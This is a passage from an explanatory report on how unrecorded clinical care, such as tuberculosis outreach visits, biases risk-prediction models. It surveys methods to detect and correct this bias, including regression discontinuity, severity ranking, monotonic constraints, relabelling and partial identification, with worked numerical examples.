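The tests also work only for features with a range of values. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, a clinician has to judge whether the direction of the effect makes sense.

### Patients just above and just below a threshold

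If staff act at a known threshold, analysts can look for a jump in outcomes there, a method called regression discontinuity. *Does Medicare Coverage Improve Cancer Detection and Mortality Outcomes?* gives the example of newborns, for whom guidelines recommend intensive care below 1,500 grams. Babies of 1,498 and 1,502 grams differ little except in the care they are likely to receive, so a jump in outcomes at 1,500 grams is probably due to that care.

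Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, describe the usual procedure. Analysts choose a narrow window around the threshold, fit a straight line to the outcomes on each side, and measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold. This requires only the score, the outcome and the threshold. To estimate the effect on patients who were treated because of the rule, analysts also need a record of treatment, because they divide the gap in outcomes by the gap in treatment rates. An analyst who doesn't know whom the workers visited can therefore still find evidence that the workers intervened at the threshold.

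Clinicians can treat patients differently above and below a test cutoff without causing a jump in outcomes there. Cattaneo and Titiunik discuss a study of 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for suspected clots in the lungs. Patients above the test's cutoff were much more likely to have a scan with a contrast dye, which doctors feared might damage the kidneys. Long-term kidney function was almost the same on both sides of the cutoff, so the dye had no detectable effect on it.

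Hospitals have used the method to evaluate risk scores. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo and colleagues, 2024) studied an alert that prompted nurses and doctors to review a patient together when a deterioration score crossed a threshold. At the threshold, the alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in the risk of an emergency team call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, partly because only 963 of the 9,938 patients were close enough to the threshold for the main analysis. A model later trained on these records without data on the alerts would probably underestimate the risk of patients just above the threshold.

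The analysis used each patient's highest score during the stay. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows how this choice can mislead. Suppose a patient's first score is just above the threshold and triggers an alert. The care he then receives keeps his next score from rising much higher. His highest score therefore stays just above the threshold, and the analyst compares him with patients just below it, although he was in more danger than they were.

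When care only ever lowers later scores, Hait's formula for the error is simple:

error = share of patients just above the threshold who are there because of earlier care × (their untreated risk − untreated risk just below the threshold)

Suppose the share is 20% and the two untreated risks are 45% and 35%. The error is 2 points, so a treatment that lowers risk by 4 points seems to lower it by only 2. An analyst can spot this because more patients will score just above the threshold than just below it. But if early care lowers some later scores and raises others, perhaps because closer monitoring picks up worse readings, the patient counts on the two sides can balance and hide the error. In one of Hait's examples of this kind, a true reduction of 4 points appears as an increase of 1. Using each patient's first score avoids the problem if early and late treatment work equally well. Hait doesn't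 reassess the hospital study, so its result may still be right.

The Mumbai tuberculosis data are poorly suited to a threshold comparison. Missed doses are counted in whole numbers, so patients on either side of the dashboard's threshold differ by a full missed dose in a week. Workers could also change the count by entering doses by hand. Cattaneo and Titiunik warn that the method can fail when clinicians influence the score, because patients on either side of the threshold may then differ in other ways.

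A programme that assigns outreach by a computed risk score is a better candidate. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* describes one that assigned 80,424 patients at medium or high predicted risk to follow-up after discharge from 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. Even without a contact log, an analyst could look for a jump in readmissions at the cutoff. The standard method assumes that the model and the cutoff stay fixed, so it does not apply if a programme changes either one. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (Odeh-Couvertier and Zayas-Cabán, 2025) proposes a version that allows for such changes and tests it in simulations of heart disease prevention.

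These comparisons detect only care that starts at the threshold. If a nurse phones patients who sounded unwell at their last appointment, her calls won't produce a jump anywhere.

### Recoveries that come too regularly

The order of events in a patient's record can also be a sign of unrecorded care, as with the Mumbai patient whose missed week was followed by a good one. Killian and colleagues use this pattern as an illustration but don't report how often it occurred.

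An analyst could check for unrecorded care by grouping patients by how many doses they missed in one week and calculating how many they missed in the next. Normally, patients who miss more doses in one week should also miss more in the next. If patients who missed five doses miss fewer the next week than those who missed three, or if recoveries cluster just after the point at which workers are supposed to visit, unrecorded contact is a plausible cause.

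Patients tend to do better after an unusually bad week even without unrecorded care, because whatever caused it, such as a phone fault or a trip away, often ends on its own. Comparing patients who qualify for a visit with those who don't reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since patients who miss more doses also have more room to improve.

The recovery may also reflect a change in phone calls rather than in pill-taking. Thomas, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Differences in the Acceptability of 99DOTS, a Cell Phone–Based Strategy*, interviewed patients in Mumbai, Chennai and Vellore. Some said staff had told them off for not calling, even though they were taking their pills regularly. If such a patient starts to call, the record will show a recovery from a lapse in pill-taking that never happened. The contact from staff will have changed the label without improving the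 patient's health.

### Comparing clinics and periods

Another test is to compare clinics with different numbers of staff, because a well-staffed clinic can visit more patients. The simplest way is to check a model's calibration at each clinic. If patients at clinics with few staff do worse than predicted, they may be missing unrecorded care that improved outcomes in the training data. But these clinics are often in poor areas, where patients may do worse for other reasons.

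Analysts can learn more by comparing the gap in observed risk between high-risk and low-risk patients at each clinic. In the example of groups A and B, the observed risks were 13% and 15% with home visits, but they would be 40% and 15% at a clinic that made none. If poverty added five points to everyone's risk at that clinic, the gap would still be 25 points. Poverty could mislead the analyst, however, if it raised group A's risk more than group B's.

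Recording habits also differ between clinics. Killian and colleagues observed that health centres in Mumbai had different practices for entering doses by hand, so the same entry could mean different things at different centres. A difference between two clinics may therefore come from how they keep records.

Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, use data from several sites in a formal test for a related problem, unrecorded factors that influence both who gets treated and who does well. They take pairs of patients from the same hospital and check whether the first patient's treatment helps to predict the second's outcome, after accounting for the second's own treatment and both patients' recorded features. If it does, the hospital's patients probably share some hidden factor that affects both treatment and outcome.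 In simulations, the test usually gave the right answer, especially when the hidden factor caused a large bias.

The test requires a record of treatment, so it can't detect a home visit that nobody logged. It could help a developer who has treatment data but suspects that some of the reasons for treatment are missing. It also assumes that the differences between hospitals are independent of each other, for example that hospitals with sicker patients are no quicker to treat a given patient. This assumption is doubtful wherever health services send more staff to the areas with the greatest need.

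An analyst can also compare periods at the same clinic instead of comparing clinics. If an outreach team loses its funding or goes on strike, patients who depended on it should do worse than the model predicts, while other patients do about as well as before. When a new service starts, the patients it helps should do better than predicted, again with little change for the others.

Several things often change at once. Thomas and colleagues describe a study in four districts of Karnataka that compared HIV clinics using 99DOTS with clinics that had not adopted it. After adjustment, tuberculosis patients at the clinics using it had about 1.3 times the risk of death, dropout or treatment failure. But those clinics had also switched from three doses a week to daily doses, and their staff had taken over tuberculosis treatment from another service. Any of these changes could have affected the outcomes.

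Kaiser Permanente's later experience shows how much a before-and-after comparison can differ from a randomised one. In 2022, 9,959 low-risk patients were randomly assigned to usual care or to a programme that included weekly phone calls for 30 days (Marafino, Plimier and colleagues, 2025). Readmission rates were 8.2% with usual care and 7.7% in the programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the ratio of observed to expected readmissions had fallen significantly going into the trial and then stayed low. Someone who saw only that ratio might have credited the calls with the whole improvement.

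### Asking workers and patients

The most direct way to detect unrecorded care is to ask the people who gave or received it. Thomas and colleagues interviewed 62 patients and 31 health workers between February 2017 and August 2018, almost exactly the period covered by the Mumbai data. One patient in Mumbai said staff had visited his home four or five times, while another said they had promised to come and never did. These answers confirm that visits took place and suggest that some patients got far more attention than others, which a developer could not have learned from the dose records.

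They don't show how many patients received visits. The researchers chose participants for variety, not to represent all patients, and avoided counting how many gave each answer.

Interviews can also uncover habits that no statistical test would find. Workers in Mumbai told Killian and colleagues that they often get a sense within the first month of which patients will do badly. If they act on that impression, the dashboard's threshold is only part of the treatment policy. But workers may describe the official rule instead of what they actually do, particularly if they think a supervisor will see the answer.

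Measuring how common unrecorded care is requires auditing a sample of patients. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS, a Novel Cellphone-based Strategy* (Thomas, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) is the best example from tuberculosis care, although it checked pill-taking rather than visits. Researchers made unannounced visits to 597 patients' homes on randomly chosen days and tested the patients' urine for one of the tuberculosis drugs. The test detects nearly all doses taken between 6 and 48 hours earlier. It was positive for 88% of patients. Among those whose phone calls suggested that they had stopped taking their pills, 79% had in fact taken them.

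The audit also found that the doses workers entered by hand, after phoning patients who hadn't called, could make the record less reliable. Using only patients' own calls, the system missed about four in ten of the patients who were not taking their medicine. With the workers' entries included, it missed about six in ten, perhaps because patients were reluctant to admit to a health worker that they had stopped. In these cases, the worker's phone call made a patient's risk look lower than it was.

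This audit probably gives too favourable a picture because 22% of eligible patients didn't enrol or couldn't be found, and these patients may have been less engaged with their treatment.

Where health workers keep a contact log, an audit can check how complete it is. *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB* (Kiwanuka, Kityamuwesi et al., 2023) covers 462 patients in Uganda whose health workers could log their support in an app. The workers logged 980 phone calls, 157 home visits and 219 extra clinic visits. Of the 409 patients who ever went more than three days without calling, 64% had at least one logged contact.

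In a separate survey of 83 patients, 72% said their health worker contacted them when they forgot to take their medicine or to call. The two percentages come from different groups and different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure unrecorded care. But workers also confirmed about 40% of all doses by asking patients in person or over the phone. Some of that contact would have happened at ordinary appointments, but the log may well have missed many calls.

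For a closer check, auditors could choose patients at random, ask them who had called or visited in the past month, and compare the answers with the log. They should sample patients with high and low risk scores separately, because coverage may differ between the two groups. The sample needn't be large. If 90 out of 100 high-scoring patients report a visit, the margin of error is about six points, which is precise enough to distinguish them from a group that staff rarely visit. However, patients forget calls, and the audit covers only current care. If the training data are five years old and the staff have changed since then, auditors may not find anyone who can describe the care patients received at the time.

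## Changing the training data, the label or the model

A developer who finds signs of unrecorded care in a model can try to repair it without estimating how much the care helped. Some repairs replace the label with a measure that treatment has not yet had time to change. Others alter the model, or remove patients and periods in which staff probably intervened. Developers can use severity rankings or edit the model even if staff logged no calls or visits, but they need a treatment record or an intervention proxy to relabel or remove treated patients.

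### Training on severity instead of outcomes

Dyagilev and Saria train their score on how ill a patient is at a given moment, because later treatment can change whether the patient dies or recovers but not how ill they were beforehand. They point out that doctors find it hard to put a number on how ill someone is, but can often say which of two patients is worse. Each training example is therefore a pair of patient states (each a set of readings taken at one moment) with a judgement of which is more severe.

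In the simpler version, the score g multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results. The algorithm looks for the weights w that make this total as small as possible:

½‖w‖² + a × average over O of max(0, 1 − [g(worse) − g(better)]) + b × average over S of ([g(later) − g(earlier)] ÷ time between)²

O is the set of ranked pairs, S is the set of consecutive readings from the same patient, and the developer chooses the constants a and b.

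The middle term penalises pairs that are ranked wrongly or by too small a margin. A pair adds nothing if the worse state scores at least one point higher, 0.6 if it scores only 0.4 higher, and 1.5 if it scores 0.5 lower. The first term, half the sum of the squared weights, stops the algorithm from reaching the one-point margin just by scaling up every weight.

The last term penalises abrupt changes. A two-point rise within an hour adds 4 to the penalty, while the same rise over four hours adds 0.25. This suits sepsis, whose severity doesn't change within minutes. The penalty also helps when the rankings come from a guideline with only a few stages. In a simulation, a score trained with a weak penalty matched the stages, and a stronger penalty made it depend on the underlying measurements.

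The formula doesn't use deaths, so a treatment that prevents them can't make a patient's earlier condition look safer. A more flexible version of the score uses small decision trees instead of a weighted sum.

### The simulated flu

To test the method, Dyagilev and Saria invented a flu in which each patient has a temperature and a white cell count, each on a ten-level scale. In half the patients the temperature tends to get worse, and in the other half the white cell count does. At each time step, the worsening measurement rises a level with probability 0.5, stays the same with probability 0.3 and falls with probability 0.2. The other measurement mostly stays the same. Patients at levels 1 and 2 may go home, and a patient who reaches level 10 dies. At levels 6 to 9 staff may give a treatment, which always returns the patient to a mild state.

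The researchers trained each model on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on another 1,000. They trained logistic regression to predict death within the next ten steps. For the severity scores, they drew random pairs of states and called one state worse if one of its measurements was at least two levels higher and its other measurement was at least as high. The table gives each model's discrimination (AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing) as the treatment policy changes. The percentages are the chance of treatment in a severe state.

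| Treatment in training data | Treatment in test data | Logistic regression | Linear severity score | Tree-based severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| High temperature, 10% | High temperature, 10% | 0.978 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| High temperature, 10% | None | 0.963 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| High temperature, 30% | None | 0.769 | 0.973 | 0.981 |
| High temperature, 30% | High white cell count, 30% | 0.510 | 0.978 | 0.996 |

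Logistic regression does well as long as the treatment policy stays the same. In the last two rows, staff treated so many feverish patients in the training data that few of them died, so the model learned only a weak link between fever and death. When the treatment stops, more feverish patients die and the model misses many of them. In the last row, staff also rescue the patients the model ranks as most at risk, and its ranking becomes no better than chance.

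The severity scores barely change, but the researchers ranked every pair correctly because they knew how the disease worked. The experiment shows that correct rankings protect a score from a change in treatment, but not how easily anyone can get such rankings for a real disease.

### Sepsis in intensive care

Dyagilev and Saria also trained scores on the records of 16,234 adults in intensive care in Boston, using 45 features. They ranked patient states by the four stages of a sepsis guideline, which range from no sign of sepsis to septic shock, and drew 12,000 training pairs of states at different stages.

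The tree-based score ranked the worse state higher in 94.6% of new pairs, and the linear score did so in 86.0%. Two standard severity scores, APACHE II and SOFA, did so in 68% and 63%. This comparison is biased towards the new scores because they were trained using the same guideline that determined the correct answers.

The new scores were also tested on more than the guideline's stages. In at least 70% of the 587 patients who developed septic shock, the scores were higher in the last six hours before shock than in the six hours before that. The scores' trend improved after at least 75% of 81 infusions of fluid, a common treatment for low blood pressure in sepsis. The tree-based score predicted shock within 48 hours about as well as a model trained for that purpose (0.878 against 0.864).

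Training on severity therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all. However, the training and test patients came from the same hospital and received the same kind of care, so only the flu simulation tests whether the scores stay accurate when treatment changes. Dyagilev and Saria say this needs further analysis.

The method's main drawback is that someone has to supply valid rankings. Experts can't realistically judge thousands of pairs, although in other experiments about 150 comparisons were enough to match APACHE II and SOFA. In tuberculosis programmes, a health worker would instead have to judge which of two patients is closer to giving up treatment, and may simply favour the patients workers already visit.

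Rankings also don't correct for treatment that came before the readings. If a drug is raising a patient's blood pressure, the guideline may place the patient at too mild a stage. The two most severe stages also required the patient's record to mention sepsis or contain a diagnosis code for infection, so patients whose infection went unrecognised could be ranked as less ill than they were.

### Why a severity score is not a percentage

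A severity score ranks patients, but a score of 6 doesn't mean twice the risk of a score of 3. A doctor who offers statins above a 10% risk has to convert the score into a percentage risk before using it.

*A Machine-Learned Comorbidity Index* (2026) converts a learned severity score into a percentage risk of outcomes such as death in hospital. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. Because those outcomes reflect the care that patients received, the percentages are estimates of risk under current care.

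In the earlier example with home visits, groups A and B had untreated risks of 40% and 15% but observed risks of 13% and 15%. Suppose a severity score correctly ranks everyone in A above everyone in B. To match the observed risks, the curve would have to fall as the score rises, which isn't allowed. The best fit is therefore a flat line, which gives both groups 14% and loses the score's correct ranking.

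### Deleting or redrawing a term

A developer can also keep the original label and change how the model uses a suspect feature. This is simplest in an additive model, which has a separate term for each feature. Caruana and colleagues point out that a developer could set the asthma term in their pneumonia model to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the model's predictions overall.

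In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe software that lets doctors make such edits on screen. Working with a doctor, they deleted the asthma term from the same pneumonia model, so that asthma no longer affected a patient's score. They call this edit conservative because asthma patients may well have a higher risk than others. The data can't show how much higher that risk is. If asthma does protect against severe infection, which is one explanation for the later studies' results, the edit removed a true effect.

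The same team edited a sepsis model trained on 26,564 children. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103°F and 104°F, possibly because doctors waited to see whether fever medicine would work and so started sepsis treatment too late for it to be counted. The team flattened the dip. Because the doctor preferred false alarms to missed cases, they also raised the risk for very low blood pressure, although many of those readings were probably errors. For a model used in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, they say they might lower predicted risks instead. An edited score can therefore include a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and someone who reads it as a plain estimate of risk may be misled.

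Accuracy doesn't reliably show whether an edit is right. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, and the team raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the edit affected just 28 patients in the sample, and their outcomes also reflected the care they had received. A data scientist who tried the software worried that people could add any relationship they wanted. The software keeps a history of edits and shows which patients they affect, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out harmful changes.

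### Other features that carry the same signal

Deleting the asthma term leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the pneumonia model, chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, so it would still lower the prediction for a patient with both conditions. The developer has to find and judge every such term.

Dropping the feature and retraining the model can bring back some of the bias, because other features may take over its role. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a correlated feature and retraining changes the remaining terms. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a genetics tool, similarly notes that removing a feature barely affects accuracy if a strongly correlated one still provides the information.

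Suppose a developer drops the feature that separates groups A and B, but the data also show who takes a certain medicine that has no effect on the outcome. In group A, 90% of people take it, compared with 10% in group B. The retrained model will predict a risk of 13.2% for people on the medicine and 14.8% for everyone else. The gap between the two predictions has narrowed only from 2 points to 1.6, and most of group A still ranks below most of group B.

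Caruana and colleagues also mention the option of training only on patients without asthma. With no data on asthma patients, the model would score them as if they didn't have the condition, and it could not estimate whether asthma makes their other symptoms more dangerous.

### Forcing risk to rise with a feature

A monotonic constraint is a training rule that predicted risk may never fall as a chosen feature gets worse. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 435 patients from a British bladder cancer trial. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients with the earliest stage of tumour (Ta) but only 28.4% of those at the next stage (T1). The researchers think patients with more advanced disease probably received more aggressive treatment, though they can't fully separate the effects of treatment and severity.

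An ordinary tree-based model learned the reversed pattern. Raising a patient's stage by one level, with everything else the same, lowered the predicted risk in 74.3% of cases. Constraining seven features, including stage, grade and number of tumours, removed all the reversals, and discrimination was about the same as before (0.723 against 0.718).

However, the constrained model still didn't link advanced tumours to higher risk. Among the 18 features, stage fell to 17th in importance, and carcinoma in situ, another sign of high-risk disease, came last. As with the isotonic curve, a flat line fits best when the data slope downwards and the model isn't allowed to. The model kept its accuracy by relying on other features. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model with no stage effect is safer than one with a reversed effect. That is reasonable, but the model's predictions still don't show doctors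 that an advanced stage is dangerous without aggressive treatment.

They also removed combined features that included stage or carcinoma in situ, since the model could have used them to get around the constraint. Developers can remove features built from a constrained feature, but other features may be correlated with it in ways that are harder to spot.

A constraint also has no effect if treatment has flattened a risk curve without reversing it. In the earlier example of a curve with no jump or peak, observed risk still rises with the test result. The model already satisfies the constraint, so it would still understate the highest risk by 20 points.

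In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) help explain why constraints often don't reduce accuracy. They used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer and asked clinicians which features should always raise or lower the chance of surviving ten years. Adding these rules didn't make the model perform worse. They point out that many models can fit the same data about equally well but differ in the effects they assign to individual features. The choice between such models then depends on the clinicians' knowledge, because the data can't show which is right. All the men had received surgery or radiotherapy, so even the constrained model predicts survival after treatment.

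Some reversals are just noise, and constraints help with these too. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) uses a constraint to stop a model from rating patients in the deepest coma as safer than patients in a slightly lighter one. But the expected direction has to hold for everyone the model will score. Forcing risk to keep rising with creatinine, for example, could overstate the danger for patients on long-term dialysis.

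### Counting treatment as a bad outcome

Caruana and colleagues also mention fixing the asthma problem by recording every asthma patient as having died, to reflect the care they received, but they note that this confuses care with death. Researchers often use a milder version that counts the treatment itself as one of the bad outcomes. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* found this approach in 80 of its 302 cardiovascular articles.

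If a developer relabelled the 900 visited patients in group A as having had the outcome, the group's apparent risk would be 94%, because 40 of the 100 unvisited patients also had it. Group B would stay at 15%. The groups would then be in the correct order, but only because the workers visited the right people, and 94% is far above group A's true untreated risk of 40%.

If workers choose patients for reasons other than risk, relabelling can create an error. Suppose they visit half of the patients who live near the clinic, whose untreated risk is 10%, and none of those who live far away, whose untreated risk is 40%. Counting every visited patient as having had the outcome raises the nearby patients' apparent risk to 55%, while the distant patients' stays at 40%. As with the Dutch Covid-19 model that counted intensive care as a bad outcome, the kinds of patients who received help before get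 higher scores.

The children's sepsis model that Wang and colleagues edited predicts only whether a child received sepsis treatment. A child whose sepsis went untreated counts as a negative case, so redrawing a few of the model's curves can't fully correct it.

Relabelling makes more sense when staff give a treatment, such as emergency surgery for a blocked artery, only after a patient has clearly deteriorated, because the treatment is then evidence of the deterioration. The tuberculosis researchers in Mumbai used the deterioration itself as the label.

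### Removing treated patients

Removing everyone who received the intervention seems the most direct repair, and 79 of the 302 cardiovascular articles did this. It works if staff chose whom to treat at random, but Zugna and colleagues note that doctors usually choose treatments according to a patient's characteristics, apparent risk and life expectancy. Removal can also work if the recorded features explain these choices, as long as some untreated patients of every kind remain.

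Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the data, but half have an untreated risk of 60% and half have 20%, so the average is 40%. Workers can tell the two groups apart. They visit 80% of the high-risk half and 20% of the low-risk half, and each visit halves the patient's risk. A model trained on everyone will estimate a risk of 27%. If the developer learns who had visits and removes those patients, 100 high-risk and 400 low-risk patients remain, and the estimate rises only to 28%. Removing half the data corrects just one point of the 13-point error, because most of the patients the workers didn't visit were low-risk.

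Similarly, in Pajouheshnia and colleagues' simulation with a strict treatment threshold, treatment lowered the correct model's apparent discrimination from 0.67 to 0.59, and excluding the treated patients raised it only to 0.60.

Removing only the treated patients who did well causes the opposite error. When Dyagilev and Saria built a model to predict septic shock, they left out patients who received fluids and never went into shock, because the fluids might have prevented it. Suppose 100 similar patients have an untreated risk of 40%. Staff give fluids to 80 of them, and 20 of the 80 still go into shock. Of the 20 patients without fluids, 8 go into shock. Removing the 60 treated patients who avoided shock leaves 28 cases among 40 patients, an apparent risk of 70%.

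### Keeping only periods without an intervention

A developer can keep the periods in which an intervention was unlikely instead of removing whole patients. The screen used in Mumbai is an example. It matters whether the developer selects each period using only what was known at its start or also what happened later.

Suppose 1,000 patients begin a week in the same condition, and 300 of them would miss several doses without help. Workers notice and visit 200 of the 300 before the week is over. If the developer keeps only the weeks without a visit, this removes those 200 patients because they were getting worse. Of the 800 who remain, 100 miss several doses, so a risk of 30% appears to be 12.5%.

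Developers can avoid this error by selecting periods by the patient's condition at the start rather than by how the patient later fared, though the model then covers fewer kinds of patients. This works only if the label is also settled before staff can respond, as it was in Mumbai if workers visited only the patients the dashboard had flagged.

These conditions are easier to meet over short periods. If a patient has a 5% chance of an unrecorded contact each day, independent of other days, about 70% of weeks will pass without one, but only 21% of 30-day periods and about one in 10,000 six-month periods will. The few patients whom nobody contacts for six months are probably unusual, perhaps because they are very reliable or because staff have lost touch with them. A developer who wants typical patients therefore has to predict something that happens within days, such as missed doses, even if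 the programme's main concern is who will die or drop out months later.

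## Estimating untreated risk when the intervention was never recorded

The repairs described so far avoid estimating how much the unrecorded care helped. A developer who needs the untreated risk as a percentage has to make that estimate, using information from outside the patient record.

### Working back from the observed risk

If an analyst knows roughly how many patients staff reached and how well the intervention works, the simplest method is back-calculation:

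untreated risk = observed risk ÷ (1 − coverage × relative risk reduction)

The relative risk reduction is the fraction by which the intervention lowers a patient's risk. A visit that lowers a patient's risk from 40% to 10% has a relative risk reduction of 75%. The formula follows from the identity for observed risk if the patients staff reached had the same average untreated risk as the rest of their group.

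In the earlier two-group example, 13% of group A had a bad outcome and a visit cut risk by three quarters. The formula gives an untreated risk of about 27% if coverage was 70%, 40% if it was 90% (the true figure in the example), and 52% if workers visited everyone.

Coverage might come from staff rosters or an audit, and the relative reduction usually comes from a trial. Errors in either matter most when the care was widespread and effective. If coverage in group A was between 85% and 95%, the untreated risk was between 36% and 45%. If coverage was 90% but the relative reduction was between 65% and 85%, the range is 31% to 55%. The formula also magnifies chance variation. With 1,000 patients and 90% coverage, the margin of error roughly triples, from two percentage points for the 13% to six for the untreated risk. For an intervention that reached a fifth of patients and cut their risk by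 a fifth, the formula only changes 13% to 13.5%, so these uncertainties matter little.

Analysts also need to check whether a trial reports a reduction in risk or in odds. A three-quarters reduction lowers a 40% risk to 10% if it applies to the risk, but only to 14% if it applies to the odds.

The formula underestimates untreated risk when workers pick the sickest patients within a group. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical-looking patients, workers visited 80% of the half with an untreated risk of 60% and 20% of the half with an untreated risk of 20%. Each visit halved the risk. The observed risk was 27% and coverage was 50%, so the formula gives an untreated risk of 36%, but the true average was 40%.

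The error arises because the visited half of the patients would have had more than half of the bad outcomes. Without visits, 400 patients would have had a bad outcome, and 260 of them (65%) were among those visited. Using 65% in place of the coverage gives the correct untreated risk of 40%. Analysts can't observe this share, but they can set limits on it. It equals the coverage if workers choose patients at random, and it is 100% if they visit every patient who would otherwise have a bad outcome. For group A at 70% coverage, the untreated risk is therefore between 27% and 52%, as long as the workers are no worse than chance at choosing whom to visit.

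### How much hidden care would reverse a ranking

Often nobody knows the coverage even roughly. An analyst can then turn the calculation around and ask how much unrecorded care it would take to change a decision. Group A, with an observed risk of 13%, has a higher untreated risk than group B, with 15%, if

(1 − coverage × reduction in A) ÷ (1 − coverage × reduction in B) < 13 ÷ 15

The table shows what share of group A the workers must have visited for this to be true, assuming they chose patients at random within each group.

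| Coverage in group B | Visits cut risk by 75% | Visits cut risk by 50% | Visits cut risk by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 27% | 67% |
| 25% | 39% | 48% | 88% |
| 50% | 61% | 70% | Impossible |

If nobody visited group B and visits halve the risk, a two-point gap in observed risk is weak evidence that B needs more help, because group A has the higher untreated risk if workers visited more than 27% of it. A manager who knows the programme may be able to say whether they did, even without knowing the actual figure. If workers picked the sickest patients in group A, its untreated risk would exceed B's at even lower coverage.

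A wider gap between the observed risks can rule out a reversal. Suppose the observed risks were 5% and 15%, and a visit halves the risk. Even if everyone in the first group had a visit, that group's untreated risk would have been only 10%, which is still lower than the second group's.

### Ranges that need fewer assumptions

Economists have developed a more general approach called partial identification, which finds the whole range of answers compatible with the data and a stated set of assumptions. It is easiest to follow when the treatment is recorded. Suppose workers visited 900 of the 1,000 patients in group A, and 40 of the other 100 had a bad outcome. Without visits, anywhere from none to all of the 900 might also have had a bad outcome, so the group's untreated risk is between 4% and 94%. Relabelling every visited patient as a bad outcome gives the same upper limit.

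Ranges this wide are typical. Molinari's survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that without further assumptions, the range for a treatment's average effect always includes zero, so the data can't show whether the treatment helps or harms. It recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range.

One natural assumption is that visits never cause a bad outcome. If so, the 90 visited patients who had a bad outcome would also have had one without a visit, and the lower limit on the untreated risk rises from 4% to 13%. This limit equals the observed risk, so an analyst can calculate it without knowing who had a visit.

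*Missing Treatments* (Molinari, 2010) studies data in which some people's treatment status is unknown. Without an assumption about the treatment's effect, the range of possible estimates depends on what the analyst already knows about the missing treatments. If the analyst assumes that treatment can only push the outcome in one direction, the data give an informative range without that knowledge. Its example is a survey of drug use and employment among young Americans. But if treatment is missing for every patient, the assumption sets only a lower limit on untreated risk, so Group A's could be anything from 13% to 100%.

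Staffing records can put an upper limit on the untreated risk. If the clinic had enough nurses to visit at most 200 of the 1,000 patients, the visits prevented at most 200 bad outcomes, and the untreated risk was at most 33%. *The impact of the National School Lunch Program on child health* uses the same kind of information. Its survey data contain errors about which children received school lunches, but official totals limit how many of the reports can be wrong.

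Such a range may be enough for a planner to choose between groups. If another group gets no visits and has an observed risk of 35%, its untreated risk is certainly higher than group A's. A planner may even be able to choose between groups whose ranges overlap. Suppose workers visited exactly 200 patients in group A, nobody knows which, and a visit halves the risk. Those visits prevented between 0 and 100 bad outcomes. Moving them to randomly chosen patients in group B, which has a 15% risk and no visits, would prevent 15. The move could therefore prevent at most 15 more bad outcomes than leaving the visits in group A, but it could also lead to as many as 85 more bad outcomes.

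If the workers choose at random, their visits prevent about 14 bad outcomes, so moving the visits makes almost no difference. If they have any skill at picking patients, the visits should stay where they are. The planner can reach this conclusion without knowing group A's untreated risk. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defends ranges on similar grounds. It argues that researchers who insist on a single estimate often estimate something with little relevance to the decision, whereas a range can directly inform the choice of treatment.

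Analysts can narrow the range further with what economists call an instrument, something that changes how many patients staff treat without otherwise affecting the outcome. Molinari's survey describes a study of a heart catheter used in intensive care that took the day of admission as its instrument, because doctors insert fewer catheters at weekends. The study found that, for some diagnoses, the catheter increased mortality at 30 days and beyond.

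An instrument helps even when the treatment, unlike the catheters, was never recorded. Suppose 13% of group A have a bad outcome in ordinary weeks and 18% in weeks when the visiting nurse is on leave. If visits never harm and the patients are otherwise alike, the untreated risk is at least 18%, because a colleague may still have visited some patients during the leave. At least 5% of patients must also have received a visit only because the nurse was at work, since visiting one patient can prevent at most one bad outcome. *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment* (2021) derives limits on this share that can be calculated even if treatment is missing for everyone.

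### When the log is incomplete or wrong

An incomplete contact log is more informative than no log if the gaps are random. Suppose workers visited 500 of 1,000 similar patients and lowered their risk of a bad outcome from 40% to 20%, but logged only 300 of the visits. Of the 300 patients with an entry, 60 had a bad outcome. Of the 700 without one, 240 did. That is 34%, which is closer to the untreated risk of 40% than the 30% rate across all 1,000 patients.

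An analyst who knows the total number of visits was 500 can correct this figure by subtraction. The 700 must include 200 visited patients, who should have had about 40 bad outcomes if they resemble the patients with entries. That leaves 200 bad outcomes among 500 unvisited patients, the correct 40%. In *PUATE*, Kato, Kozai and Inokuchi (2025) develop much more general estimators for data like these, in which some people are known to have been treated and everyone else's treatment status is unknown.

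The subtraction fails if the outcome affects what workers write down. For example, they might log every visit to patients who later did badly, because they expect questions, but only half of their visits to other patients. The log again has 300 entries, but 100 of the logged patients (33%) had a bad outcome, compared with 200 of the 700 patients without an entry (29%). The visits now appear harmful, and the subtraction gives an untreated risk of 27%.

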